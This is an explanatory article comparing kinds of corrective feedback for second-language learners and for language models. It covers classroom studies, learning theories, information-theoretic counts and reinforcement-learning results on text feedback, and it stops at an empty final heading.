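# Which kinds of natural-language correction teach a learner, human or model

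## Forms of correction for people and for models

Correction, also called corrective feedback, is any response in words that tells a learner something about an error they made. Language teachers routinely correct grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, and researchers have compared their methods since the 1970s. People who build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now correct them in much the same ways, by rewriting a bad answer, pointing out the fault, asking for another attempt or explaining why the answer is wrong. For both kinds of learner, the question is which of these corrections improve later performance on the task, and how much work each one takes to give.

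The effort a correction takes matters most where few people can judge the work well. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, note that software can easily grade a mathematics answer or code, but nothing comparable exists for diplomacy, moral philosophy or AI safety research. In those fields a small group of experts has to judge the outputs, and models produce text much faster than the experts can read it. If an expert has time for only a few hundred outputs, it matters whether each one gets a mark, a rewrite or a paragraph of criticism.

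### Two errors and seven replies

Suppose a learner of English says "Yesterday he go to school." Suppose also that someone asks a language model to summarize a report on a blood-pressure drug. The model describes the patients, the dose and the side effects, and omits the main finding, which is that the drug worked no better than a placebo. A teacher or user could reply to either error in any of these ways:

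| Form | Reply to the sentence | Reply to the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Recast | "Ah, he went to school yesterday." | "So 400 patients took the drug for a year, with few side effects, and it worked no better than a placebo." |
| Explicit correction | "Not 'go'. You should say 'went'." | "You left out the main finding. Add that the drug worked no better than a placebo." |
| Clarification request | "Pardon?" | "I don't follow this. What do you mean?" |
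| Repetition of the error | "Yesterday he GO to school?" | "'The trial enrolled 400 patients and recorded few side effects'?" |
| Elicitation | "Yesterday he …?" | "The trial found that the drug …?" |
| Metalinguistic clue | "You need the past tense." | "A summary of a trial needs the result." |
| Explanation | "'Yesterday' puts the action in the past, so the verb needs its past form. The past of 'go' is 'went'." | "People read a trial summary to learn whether the treatment worked, and yours doesn't tell them. The drug worked no better than a placebo." |

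Every row but the last comes from Lyster and Ranta's *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake* (1997). They recorded lessons in French immersion classrooms around Montreal, where children learn science, social studies and mathematics through French, and sorted the teachers' corrections in 18.3 hours of transcript into six forms. A later meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), *The type and linguistic foci of oral corrective feedback*, describes this list as still dominant in research that observes classrooms.

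Almost 15% of the corrections in the first round of coding combined several forms, so Lyster and Ranta needed rules for telling the forms apart. A recast becomes an explicit correction once the teacher adds any comment on the error. "How do we say that in French?" is an elicitation, whereas "Do we say that in French?" is a metalinguistic clue, because the pupil can answer it with yes or no. A bare "No" also counts as a metalinguistic clue. Explanation had no category of its own, but by these rules it counts as explicit correction when the teacher supplies the right form and as metalinguistic feedback otherwise.

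Clarification requests, repetitions, elicitations and metalinguistic clues all withhold the right form and push the learner to find it. Each of them is a self-repair prompt. (The research literature often says just "prompt", a word that people who work with models use for the text typed into one.)

The right-hand column of the table applies the typology beyond its original use. Lyster and Ranta coded errors of language but not errors of content. For example, they recorded no error when a teacher said no to a pupil who gave 1967 as the year someone invented the chocolate-covered marshmallow cookie. A missing finding is an error of content, and some of the forms fit it badly. A teacher can repeat "go" with heavy stress, but when a summary omits a finding, the user has no sentence to repeat. A recast of the spoken sentence changes one word and keeps the meaning, while a recast of the summary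 adds a fact, which may be hard to notice among other changes of wording.

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts what chatbot users write after an unsatisfactory answer into four categories. The user may repeat or rephrase the request, say that the answer was wrong and add information about the error or the fix, say only that it was wrong, or ask for something that the answer should have contained. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses the same four categories. The second category combines explicit corrections, clues and explanations, which classroom researchers separate. Rephrasing has no close classroom counterpart, since the user rewrites the question rather than the answer. Recasts are missing from the list, perhaps because a user who could easily write the correct answer would not have asked for it.

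Models can also receive a critique, a written assessment that describes what is wrong with an output and may include a way to fix it. Depending on its content, a critique can be a metalinguistic clue, an explicit correction or an explanation.

### Giving the form and marking the error

Ellis (2009), in *Corrective Feedback and Teacher Development*, arranges the forms on two axes: whether the teacher gives the right form, and whether the teacher marks the error openly. His grid looks like this once explanation has its two versions:

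| | Error not marked openly | Error marked openly |
|---|---|---|
| Right form given | Recast | Explicit correction; explanation with the right form |
| Right form withheld | Clarification request; repetition of the error | Elicitation; metalinguistic clue; explanation without the right form |

Ellis also lists gestures. In his example, a learner says "Yesterday I go cinema" and the teacher points back over one shoulder to indicate the past.

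He calls the grid somewhat crude, mainly because recasts vary in how openly they correct. A teacher who reformulates the whole sentence with a rising tone, as if checking what the learner meant, hides the correction much better than one who firmly says only "WENT". Lyster and Saito (2010), in *Oral Feedback in Classroom SLA* (SLA is second language acquisition), therefore treat openness as a continuum and rely mainly on the other axis, whether the teacher supplies the right form. They argue that a teacher can decide this on the spot but cannot fully control how open the correction seems to the learner, which depends on the setting, the length of the reply and what the learner is listening for.

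When a teacher withholds the correct form, learners can correct themselves only if they already know it, as Ellis points out. For example, "Pardon?" can prompt a learner to retrieve "went" after a slip only if the learner has met the word before. In one remedy Ellis describes, the teacher first repeats the sentence with stress on the error, then gives the correct form only if the learner fails to produce it.

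The same limit applies to models. The model in the example has the trial report, so "The trial found that the drug …?" may be enough. If the error comes from a gap in what the model knows, asking it to look again doesn't supply the missing knowledge. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language feedback for models, makes this point about models that criticize their own work.

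### Positive and negative evidence

Linguists call information about what is right positive evidence, and information that something is wrong negative evidence. The correction "Not 'go'. You should say 'went'" contains both. A self-repair prompt contains only negative evidence. A learner who hears "You need the past tense" knows that "go" was wrong, but may well try "goed". According to Lyster and Saito, recasts contain positive evidence and possibly negative evidence.

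When a teacher repeats a learner's sentence with the error fixed, whether the learner is taught anything depends on noticing that the teacher meant to correct something. In one lesson that Lyster and Ranta recorded, a pupil said "l'eau érable" for maple sap, and the teacher answered "L'eau d'érable. C'est bien." The pupil heard the missing "d'" followed immediately by praise. Teachers in these classrooms also repeated correct sentences to confirm them and build on them, so a pupil could not reliably treat repetition as a sign of error.

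An explanation carries negative evidence, positive evidence if it includes the right form, and also a rule that applies beyond the sentence at hand.

Recasts and self-repair prompts differ in the evidence they carry, in how openly they correct, and in whether they call for an answer. When an experiment finds that one works better, it is therefore hard to tell which difference was responsible. Goo and Mackey concluded that the forms are different in kind and that researchers should stop comparing recasts with the others. Lyster and Ranta rejected that conclusion in a reply. Goo and Mackey's objection does weaken explanations of *why* one form works better. It weakens the practical comparison less, because a teacher who hears "Yesterday he go to school" has to choose one reply as a whole.

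### What counts as learning

Uptake is the learner's immediate response to a correction, and it is called repair when it fixes the error. A learner who says "yes", hesitates, repeats the mistake or makes a new one has shown uptake without repair.

Repairs are easy to count, but they don't show whether the learner understood the correction. A learner who hears "He went to school" and answers "Went to school" may have understood it or may have just copied the sound. Lyster and Ranta therefore also counted the repairs that pupils produced for themselves. Recasts and explicit corrections score zero on that count by definition, since both give the answer. Elicitations are questions, which pupils tend to answer whether or not they learn anything. Lyster and Ranta's model captured only the turn right after a correction, and they wrote that claims about language learning "remain speculative".

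Psychologists make the same distinction more generally. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) measure learning by long-term retention or transfer to new situations, and performance by what learners do during practice. They warn that performance is often an unreliable index of learning. For the learner in the example, the test is whether they say "he went" unprompted weeks later, while talking about something else.

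Experiments approximate this with delayed tests. Lyster and Saito count a test as delayed when it comes two to six weeks after the lessons, and they separate tests by how freely the learner produces language. Telling a story is close to ordinary use, while judging whether a printed sentence is grammatical is further from it. A learner might pass the grammar test and still say "go" in conversation.

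### How a model changes, and when it does not

A language model produces text by repeatedly calculating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in a long first stage of training on large amounts of text, then adjust them in later stages to make the model more useful.

A correction typed into a conversation becomes part of the text from which the model calculates its next answer, so the second summary may well include the missing finding. The correction does not change the model's weights, however, and in a new conversation the model can leave the finding out again. Tayal and colleagues give the example "Step 3 has an error; try dividing by 2, not 4", which redirects one piece of work and leaves the model unchanged for future tasks. Some systems save such remarks as notes and feed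 them back in later, which makes the correction last longer, though the model still depends on having the note in its input.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, so its effects outlast the conversation. In the simplest version, developers collect requests with good answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. A corrected summary can serve as one of the good answers. It then works rather like a recast, since it shows the right version without mentioning the wrong one.

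Reinforcement learning, another way of changing the weights, has the model produce answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is usually a scalar reward, a single number with no explanation. The summary without its main finding might get 4 out of 10, but so might a complete summary written in muddled prose, so the score doesn't show which fault an answer has. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places written feedback between a scalar reward and a full demonstration of the right answer. Written feedback contains more information than a reward, because it can locate an error or suggest a fix, and it takes less work to produce than a demonstration.

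The nearest thing to later, unprompted use in a person is a model's first-attempt accuracy: how often the model is right before it receives any feedback on the task. Song and colleagues write the corresponding objective as

$$J_{\text{SingleTurn}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_0)}\,[R(x_0,y)]$$

where $x_0$ is a task, $\pi$ is the model, $y$ is an answer the model gives on seeing the task alone, and $R$ is the reward. If $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula is simply first-attempt accuracy, averaged over tasks.

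A different objective adds up the rewards from every attempt in a conversation, and this sum can rise without any improvement in first-attempt accuracy. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems on the first try and 70 of the 100 on a second try, after a critique. The summed reward is 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 per problem. Training that lifts the second figure to 90 raises the sum to 1.3 and may leave the first figure at 40, which is close to what Song and colleagues saw when they trained on the sum. Such a model has become better at using critiques, which is useful when a critic is available but doesn't help users who want a good answer on the first try.

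### Effect size

Experiments on people use different tests with different scales, so researchers convert their results into an effect size, $d$: the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean, and pooling combines the two groups' spreads:

$$d=\frac{M_1-M_2}{s_{\text{pooled}}},\qquad s_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2+(n_2-1)s_2^2}{(n_1-1)+(n_2-1)}}$$

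$M$ is a group's mean, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ its number of learners. Suppose a class that received corrections averages 14 out of 20 on a past-tense test, a class that received none averages 12, and both have a standard deviation of 4. Then $d$ = (14 − 12) / 4 = 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in the corrected class does better than about 69% of the other class. With a standard deviation of 2, the same two-point gap would give $d$ = 1.

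The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested treating effect sizes ($d$) of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as small, medium and large. Plonsky and Oswald, in *How Big Is "Big"?*, stress that Cohen offered these levels as a general guide, and that an effect size is most meaningful when compared with others from the same field. Interpreting $d$ also depends on which two means are compared. Lyster and Saito calculate one $d$ between corrected and uncorrected classes, and another for the same class before and after the lessons. The second figure includes whatever else the pupils learned in between.

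Studies of models often report results in units other than $d$. Ye and Benton, for instance, report how much of the gap between an untrained baseline and the best achievable score their methods close. This share cannot be converted into $d$, so a comparison between pupils and models can show which form of correction works better for each, but not whether the advantage is of similar size.

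## What theories of learning and information predict

Four linguistic accounts of second-language learning imply different ways for a teacher to respond to an error like "Yesterday he go to school," and one implies letting it pass. Researchers who work on models take a more mathematical approach, asking how much a learner can find out from a reply and how many attempts it therefore needs.

### The right form while the meaning is fresh

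In the early 1980s the linguist Michael Long proposed that conversation helps learners because speakers keep adjusting what they say until the learner understands it. Most researchers at the time assumed that understanding drove learning, but results from French immersion schools in Canada cast doubt on this. Yilmaz (2016) recounts in *The Linguistic Environment, Interaction and Negative Feedback* that the pupils came to read and understand spoken French about as well as native speakers but kept making errors in verb tense, prepositions, gender and basic vocabulary. In 1996 Long revised his theory, proposing that learners need language they can understand and, for some features, also something that draws their attention to the form.

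A recast can do this without stopping the conversation. Jia (2022), in *The Effect of Language Aptitude on Recast-Driven L2 Morphosyntax Acquisition*, a review of research on how learners pick up grammar from recasts, explains how. The learner already knows what the sentence means, having just said it, so has attention to spare for the wording. The learner hears the teacher's "he went" while still remembering "he go", and can compare the two. Long's account therefore favours recasts, especially short ones that change little, because a lengthy reformulation takes up the spare attention. Goo and Mackey (2013), in *The case against the case against recasts*, count more than 60 studies in this tradition and report that many found a link between recasts and learning.

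The mechanism works only when both speakers have the same meaning in mind, so it doesn't apply to the trial summary, where a recast has to add a fact.

### Noticing

According to the review *Consciousness in SLA*, Richard Schmidt drew on the experience of learning Brazilian Portuguese to argue that learners take in only what they notice in the language they hear. In 1986, Schmidt and Frota made the strongest version of this claim, that learners begin to acquire a linguistic form "if and only if" it occurs in language they understand and they consciously notice it. In the 2001 chapter *Attention*, Schmidt allows for some learning without attention but considers it too limited to matter much in practice.

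Noticing in this sense means registering an instance, such as "went" where the learner had said "go", and it doesn't require knowing any rule. An explanation is therefore optional, though it may help. Schmidt argues that explicit teaching changes what learners expect and so directs their attention to the right part of what they hear.

This account predicts that a correction of any type works to the extent that the learner notices the form it targets. A firm "WENT" should therefore work better than a whole sentence repeated in a friendly tone, even though both are recasts. "Pardon?" contains no form to notice, but it can still show learners a gap between what they can say and what they need to say, and they may then listen for "went" the next time someone uses it.

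"If and only if" means that noticing is both necessary and sufficient. A later handbook chapter, *Consciousness, Attention and Noticing*, still holds that noticing is necessary but rejects the claim that it is sufficient. Whether it is necessary is hard to test outside a laboratory, because a researcher would have to show that a learner picked up a form without ever noticing it.

### Practice in retrieval

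Robert DeKeyser and Roy Lyster treat a language as a skill. Learners first apply rules slowly and with effort, and practice in meaningful conversation gradually makes them automatic. On this view, a prompt such as "Yesterday he …?" is useful because the learner has to retrieve "went" from memory, whereas after a recast they can only repeat what the teacher just said. Lyster and Ranta (2013), in *The Case for Variety in Corrective Feedback Research*, explain that Lyster expected these two kinds of repair to involve different mental processing and so to affect learning differently.

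Self-repair prompts should work better than recasts when the learner half knows the form. In an exchange reported by Lyster and Saito, Long objected that the main goal is to acquire new knowledge, and that making old knowledge automatic is secondary. Lyster answered that a course which only presents new material gives pupils no chance to consolidate it. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, since learners need to be given new forms and also need to practise the ones they half know. Lyster and Ranta similarly advise teachers to vary their corrections, and they concede that the advantage of self-repair prompts has turned out smaller than predicted.

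### Examples without correction

Stephen Krashen holds that people acquire a language by understanding it, and that positive evidence (examples of correct usage) is enough. John Truscott goes further, arguing that correction can harm a learner's development. According to Yilmaz, researchers who share this skepticism believe that correction produces only superficial knowledge and does not change the learner's underlying competence.

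If only positive evidence produces lasting learning, self-repair prompts teach nothing lasting, because they contain none. A recast that supplies "went" teaches about as much as any other sentence containing the word. Correction also takes time from conversation, which would have supplied more examples. Different forms of correction may produce very different results on grammar exercises, but this account predicts that the differences will vanish in spontaneous speech.

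Krashen's theory does not easily explain why the French immersion pupils still made basic errors after years of comprehensible French. Long's theory doesn't easily explain it either if their classrooms resembled the ones Lyster and Ranta later recorded around Montreal, because the pupils would also have heard a great many recasts.

Another objection is logical, and the psychologist Steven Pinker developed it for children learning their first language. A learner's grammar sometimes allows everything the language allows and more. French, for instance, puts adverbs between the verb and its object, so a French speaker learning English may say "He drinks slowly his coffee". Hearing "He drinks his coffee slowly" a thousand times shows that this order is possible, but not that the other is wrong. Pinker concluded that in such cases the learner needs either negative evidence or innate knowledge that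 rules the error out, and someone who rejects correction can appeal to innate knowledge. A learner might also treat the long absence of a form as evidence against it. A language model does something like this in its first stage of training, because raising the probability of the words that occur lowers the probability of the words that don't.

### Counting the information in a reply

Information theory measures a message by the uncertainty it removes. A message that had probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries 1 bit. The average information in a right-or-wrong verdict, for a learner who succeeds with probability $p$, is

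$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

The average information in a right-or-wrong verdict reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the learner succeeds half the time. For a learner who succeeds 5% of the time, it is about 0.29 bits. "Right" carries 4.3 bits but comes only once in twenty attempts, while "wrong" carries 0.07 bits because the learner could have guessed it.

Replies that say more about the error carry much more, here for a text of 200 words:

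| Reply | Assumption | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Right" or "wrong" | The learner succeeds 50% of the time | 1 |
| "Right" or "wrong" | The learner succeeds 5% of the time | 0.29 |
| Points to the wrong word | Exactly one of the 200 words is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the one | 7.6 |
| Gives the replacement | The right word is one of 10,000, all equally likely | 13.3 |

Pointing to the wrong word and replacing it gives a learner about 21 bits, as much information as 73 right-or-wrong verdicts give when the learner succeeds 5% of the time.

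Assuming that all options are equally likely overstates the information in a correction, because anyone who knows some English can already rule out many of the 10,000 words after "Yesterday he". A learner torn evenly between "went" and "goed" gets 1 bit from hearing "went", while one who knew the word and slipped gets almost none. DeKeyser and Lyster recommend self-repair prompts for the second learner. They predict that a reply can help this learner produce the form more quickly and reliably even if it conveys nothing new about the form. Counting bits doesn't measure that improvement, so it is a poor guide to the value of practice, though a better guide to corrections that fill gaps in knowledge.

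The information in a stated rule is harder to measure, because it depends on what the learner already believes. Suppose a learner is unsure whether "yesterday" requires the past tense, and treats each of 100 verbs as a separate coin toss. The rule settles all 100 cases and carries 100 bits. A second learner already suspects that all verbs behave alike and is undecided only between two rules. For this learner, the stated rule still settles all 100 cases but carries only 1 bit. The practical value of an explanation is the number of later cases it settles, provided the learner applies it to the right ones.

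### Information sent and information learned

These figures describe what a reply could tell an ideal listener, but real learners often miss it. In one study that Yilmaz reviews, Mackey, Gass and McDonough played learners recordings of their own conversations and asked what they had been thinking when they received each correction. Learners of English identified what was being corrected in 13% of grammar corrections, and learners of Italian in 24%. For vocabulary corrections, the figures were 83% and 66%. People can forget a thought or fail to describe it, so the low figures probably understate what the learners noticed. The gap between grammar and vocabulary may also reflect the particular corrections and structures in the study, which the researchers didn't hold constant.

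A learner who knows that something was wrong still has to work out what to change, a problem Pinker called blame assignment. The error in "Yesterday he go to school" might come from not knowing "went", from not knowing that "yesterday" requires the past tense, or from a slip of the tongue. The correction "You need the past tense" helps with only some of these.

A model receives every word of a critique as input, but the critique may not change what the model learns. Song and colleagues point out that training on the total reward across a conversation would remain well defined even if someone replaced the critiques with meaningless text. A model trained this way might learn to ignore the critiques.

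### The limits of a bare verdict

Song and colleagues also prove a limit on what a model can learn from verdicts when it rarely succeeds. Reinforcement learning estimates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change to make in each weight. Consider one component of that list, and suppose that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. A single attempt gives the estimate

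$$Z=R(x,y)\,g(x,y)$$

where $R$ is the reward for answer $y$ to task $x$, and $g$ measures how strongly a small change in that component would raise the log-probability of the answer. Every wrong answer gives $Z=0$. If the model succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]=\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[Z\mid\text{success}],\qquad \mathbb{E}[Z^2]=\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[Z^2\mid\text{success}]$$

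The signal-to-noise ratio compares the average estimate with its typical size:

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Z]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]}}=\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Z\mid\text{success}]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2\mid\text{success}]}}\le\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

The final step holds because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

The number of attempts needed to estimate the component reliably, or even just its sign, grows as $1/\text{SNR}^2$, which is at least $1/\varepsilon$. At a success rate of 5%, the SNR is at most 0.22 and estimation takes on the order of 20 attempts. At 0.1%, it takes on the order of 1,000. These figures are rates of growth, and the exact number also depends on the certainty wanted.

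A second limit remains however many attempts the model makes. Its rare successes may carry information about only a few of the directions in which its internal representation of tasks could change. Training on rewards then barely changes the representation in the other directions, even with an exact gradient. Song and colleagues show that training the model to predict critiques of its answers can change the representation in those directions.

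The proofs rest on strong simplifications. All the attempts come from the model as it was at the start, whereas real training collects new attempts as the model improves, so $\varepsilon$ rises and the bound loosens. The policy is log-linear, which means that the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(\tau\,b^{\top}z(x,y)\big)$$

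Here $z$ is the learned representation of a task and an answer, $b$ contains the weights on its features, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the model prefers high-scoring answers. Each task also allows only one attempt, with no follow-up. The results therefore describe the early stage of training on a hard task, when a critique of each failure would be most useful.

The result about critiques is weaker than the result about rewards. It assumes that the critiques differ systematically from what the model would have predicted and that they vary along the neglected directions, and much of the conclusion follows from those assumptions. It also shows only that the model's representation changes. Experiments are needed to tell whether the model's answers improve.

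### A theory of learning from words alone

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that receives feedback in words and never sees its score. The learner considers many hypotheses about the problem. Each hypothesis describes the problem fully enough to determine which answers are good and what feedback each answer would get. Each time the learner receives feedback, it discards the hypotheses that the feedback contradicts.

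Their main example is a hidden solution with $L$ steps and $|S|$ possible entries at each step. They measure difficulty by the transfer eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the length of the longest series of attempts in which each new score could still surprise a learner who had absorbed the feedback on all the earlier ones. It depends heavily on the kind of feedback:

| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows as | Scale for 5 steps with 10 options each |
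|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
| Position of the first mistake | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 50 |
| Correction of the first mistake | $L$ | 5 |
| The whole solution | Constant | 1 |

A learner that gets only verdicts has to search through whole solutions. Once it knows where the first mistake is, it can keep everything before that point and try the options for one step at a time. In this small case, the position alone provides most of the reduction in search. A self-repair prompt that repeats the error with stress gives roughly that information. With 10,000 words to choose from at each of 200 places, knowing the position still leaves on the order of 2 million attempts, and the correction reduces that to 200, so supplying the right form matters far more than in the small case. Like the bit counts, this assumes the learner has no idea which options are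 plausible.

The general results need three conditions. The learner must be able to tell how good any answer would be if a given hypothesis were true. It must also be able to check a hypothesis against a reply. Finally, the feedback must be unbiased, in the sense that the true hypothesis fits the replies at least as well, on average, as any other. Under these conditions Xu and colleagues prove a bound for an algorithm they call HELiX. It gives the best answer if all the surviving hypotheses agree on one, and otherwise tries the answer that looks best under the most optimistic of them. Its regret, the total reward it loses over $T$ attempts by not knowing the best answer from the start, is at most on the order of

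$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the transfer eluder dimension and $N$ is roughly the number of hypotheses that the learner can tell apart. Since $T^{3/4}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero as long as $d$ and $N$ stay under control.

Verbal feedback is not always better than scores. Xu and colleagues prove that learning from feedback is no harder than learning from scores, as measured by the transfer eluder dimension, if the feedback lets the learner separate any two hypotheses that imply different scores. Random text doesn't help the learner separate any hypotheses, and its dimension is infinite. But the dimension can also be infinite for a problem the learner can solve at once, as when the feedback reveals the best answer but nothing about the scores of the others.

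The theory is useful for thinking about classrooms because it counts only the information that the learner can extract. If a pupil takes a recast for agreement, the recast is uninformative for that pupil because it gives no reason to discard the hypothesis that "he go" is correct. A critic who always objects to the wrong thing violates the condition that feedback be unbiased, and a learner who trusts that critic may settle on a false hypothesis.

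It is uncertain whether language models meet the conditions. A version of HELiX built on the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better at Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model did when it reasoned its way to one answer at a time. But Xu and colleagues leave open how well models can propose hypotheses that are both varied and consistent with the feedback so far.

The ranking in the table also concerns repeated attempts at the same problem. A complete solution ranks first because the learner can copy it on the next attempt, but that doesn't mean the learner will do better on a new problem.

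## How teachers and parents correct, and how learners respond

In ordinary lessons, teachers correct spoken errors mostly with recasts, and pupils respond to recasts less often than to any other form of correction. The best-known evidence comes from Lyster and Ranta's recordings of 18.3 hours of immersion classes in Montreal. The recordings cover 27 lessons by four teachers, who knew the researchers were studying classroom interaction but not that they were interested in correction.

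In about a third of their 3,268 turns, the pupils made an error, failed to fix an earlier one or slipped into English. The teachers corrected 62% of these turns, compared with 19% of grammatical errors in an earlier study of immersion classes by Patrick Allen and colleagues. Of the 686 corrections in Montreal, 55% led to uptake and 27% to repair, so pupils fixed about one error in six.

| Form | Share of corrections | Followed by uptake | Followed by repair |
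|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | 55% | 31% | 18% |
| Elicitation | 14% | 100% | 46% |
| Clarification request | 11% | 88% | 27% |
| Metalinguistic clue | 8% | 86% | 45% |
| Explicit correction | 7% | 50% | 36% |
| Repetition of the error | 5% | 78% | 31% |

Recasts still produced more repairs than any other form, 66 out of 184, because the teachers used so many of them.

The table is a poor guide to which form works best. When a correction got no uptake, it was usually because the teacher went straight on with the lesson, leaving pupils no chance to respond. The teachers also used different forms for different errors. In *Negotiation of Form, Recasts, and Explicit Correction in Relation to Error Types*, Lyster analysed the same recordings further and found that the teachers mostly recast errors of grammar and pronunciation and used self-repair prompts for errors of vocabulary.

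The teachers also differed in how often they used each form. One teacher, whose pupils had the most exposure to French, gave half of the self-repair prompts but only a quarter of the recasts. In that class 37% of corrections led to repair, compared with 18% to 32% in the other three. Part of the apparent advantage of self-repair prompts may therefore come from these pupils' better French.

### Other classrooms

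The Montreal teachers used a fairly typical mix of corrections. The pooled analysis *The type and linguistic foci of oral corrective feedback* puts recasts at 57% of all corrections and self-repair prompts at 30%, while the Montreal figures were 55% and 38%. It also finds that the shares may depend on the learners' proficiency, the teacher's experience, and whether people speak the language where the class is held.

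Learners' responses vary much more. In 2004 Younghee Sheen compared four settings: the Montreal immersion classes, language schools in New Zealand and Korea, and an adult English class in Montreal that Panova and Lyster had recorded for ten hours for *Patterns of Corrective Feedback and Uptake in an Adult ESL Classroom* (2002). Letourneau summarizes the results in *Bibliographie annotée* (2018). Recasts made up about 55% of corrections in the Canadian classes, 68% in New Zealand and 83% in Korea. Uptake followed about half of the corrections in Canada and about 80% in the other two countries.

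Learners thus responded most where teachers recast most, which is hard to explain if learners generally ignore recasts. But the groups differed in many ways. The Montreal immersion pupils were about ten years old, while most of the Korean learners had university degrees. Sato's *Constitution of form-orientation* reports that Sheen suggested the Korean learners' education helped them notice the corrections.

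A closer comparison comes from Lyster and Mori (2006), in *Interactional Feedback and Instructional Counterbalance*. They recounted the Montreal data and set it beside 14.8 hours from a Japanese immersion programme in the United States, with English-speaking children of about the same age:

| | French immersion | Japanese immersion |
|---|---|---|
| Recasts followed by uptake | 32% | 72% |
| Recasts followed by repair | 19% | 50% |
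| Self-repair prompts followed by uptake | 88% | 89% |
| Self-repair prompts followed by repair | 38% | 42% |

The French and Japanese classes responded almost identically to self-repair prompts, but the Japanese classes responded to recasts more than twice as often. Lyster and Mori propose that a correction works best when it runs against the usual emphasis of the class. Pupils in a class that concentrates on content would need a correction that openly draws attention to the language, while a recast may be enough for pupils who are already listening for correct forms. The balance of lessons fits this proposal, since language lessons made up 10.9 of the 14.8 hours recorded in the Japanese classes and 7.8 of the 18.3 hours in the French. But they devised the hypothesis to explain these classes, and only two teachers taught the Japanese ones.

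### Why a recast can sound like agreement

Lyster (1998), in *Recasts, Repetition, and Ambiguity in L2 Classroom Discourse*, compared the 377 recasts in the Montreal recordings with the teachers' 600-plus repetitions of correct sentences. Teachers used both for the same purposes, such as confirming an answer or asking for more information, and in the same proportions. They also used words of approval like "très bien" equally often with recasts, with repetitions, and after errors they let pass.

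These counts, combined with Lyster and Ranta's totals, show that an echo by itself is little evidence of an error. About 34% of all the pupils' turns contained an error, compared with at most 39% of the turns that a teacher echoed, with or without a change. A pupil therefore has to spot the changed word to recognize a recast.

Lyster's *Form in immersion classroom discourse* reproduces a science lesson about a drop of water that shows how confusing a teacher's feedback can be. One pupil said the drop wanted to warm up because "elle est trop froid", which is wrong because French uses "avoir" (to have) for feeling cold. The teacher replied "Parce qu'elle a trop froid, O.K." Earlier, a pupil had said in correct French that a fish was going to drink the drop. The teacher repeated that sentence as a question and then said no, because the fish had no such plan. The teacher's approval depended on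 whether the answer was true, so it gave the pupils no information about their French.

Even a pupil who hears the difference between "est" and "a" might conclude that both are acceptable. This is consistent with Mackey, Gass and McDonough (2000), in which learners seldom recognized what a grammar correction was about. Lyster and Mori mention that learners in that study who had repeated a recast were more likely to have understood it as a correction.

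Some recasts are easier to notice than others. In French immersion classes that Craig Chaudron observed in the 1970s, pupils were more likely to answer correctly when the teacher shortened the sentence to the part with the error and stressed it or used a questioning tone. Sato also notes that learners recognize recasts more readily in laboratories, where they usually talk to one person and researchers have sometimes told them to expect corrections. Recasts may therefore achieve less in a class of 25 children than in a laboratory.

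### Parents

Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents very rarely correct young children's grammar openly. Like the immersion teachers, the parents they studied approved or disapproved of what a child said according to whether it was true. A child who said "he a girl" about her mother was told "That's right."

Open correction may not work well at that age anyway. In an exchange that David McNeill published in 1966, a child says "Nobody don't like me" and the mother answers "No, say, 'nobody likes me.'" After they repeat this several times, the child says "Nobody don't likes me." The child has picked up the verb ending but missed the double negative, which the mother was trying to correct. This is only one conversation, but it shows that even a correction that states the right form can leave a learner unsure which part to change.

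Parents do recast, however. Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark (2003) followed five children learning English or French and found that adults reformulated faulty sentences more often than they repeated correct ones. A parent's repetition or reformulation is therefore a better sign of an error than an immersion teacher's. The children also noticed these replies, often accepting or repeating the new version and objecting when the adult had misunderstood them.

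Researchers disagree about whether children need this help. Gary Marcus argued in 1993 that parents' responses are too inconsistent to teach grammar, and calculated that a child would need feedback on the same faulty sentence about 85 times before dropping it. Children rarely repeat a sentence that often. Marcus treated the parent's reply as an unreliable sign of an error, but a reformulation also supplies the right form just after the wrong one, and a child who compares the two could learn from far fewer examples. A case study of a boy who could not speak is stronger evidence for Marcus's side. The boy had no sentences for anyone to correct, but he still learned grammatical rules. At least some children can therefore learn grammar without correction, though others may still learn faster with it.

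### Language models as teachers

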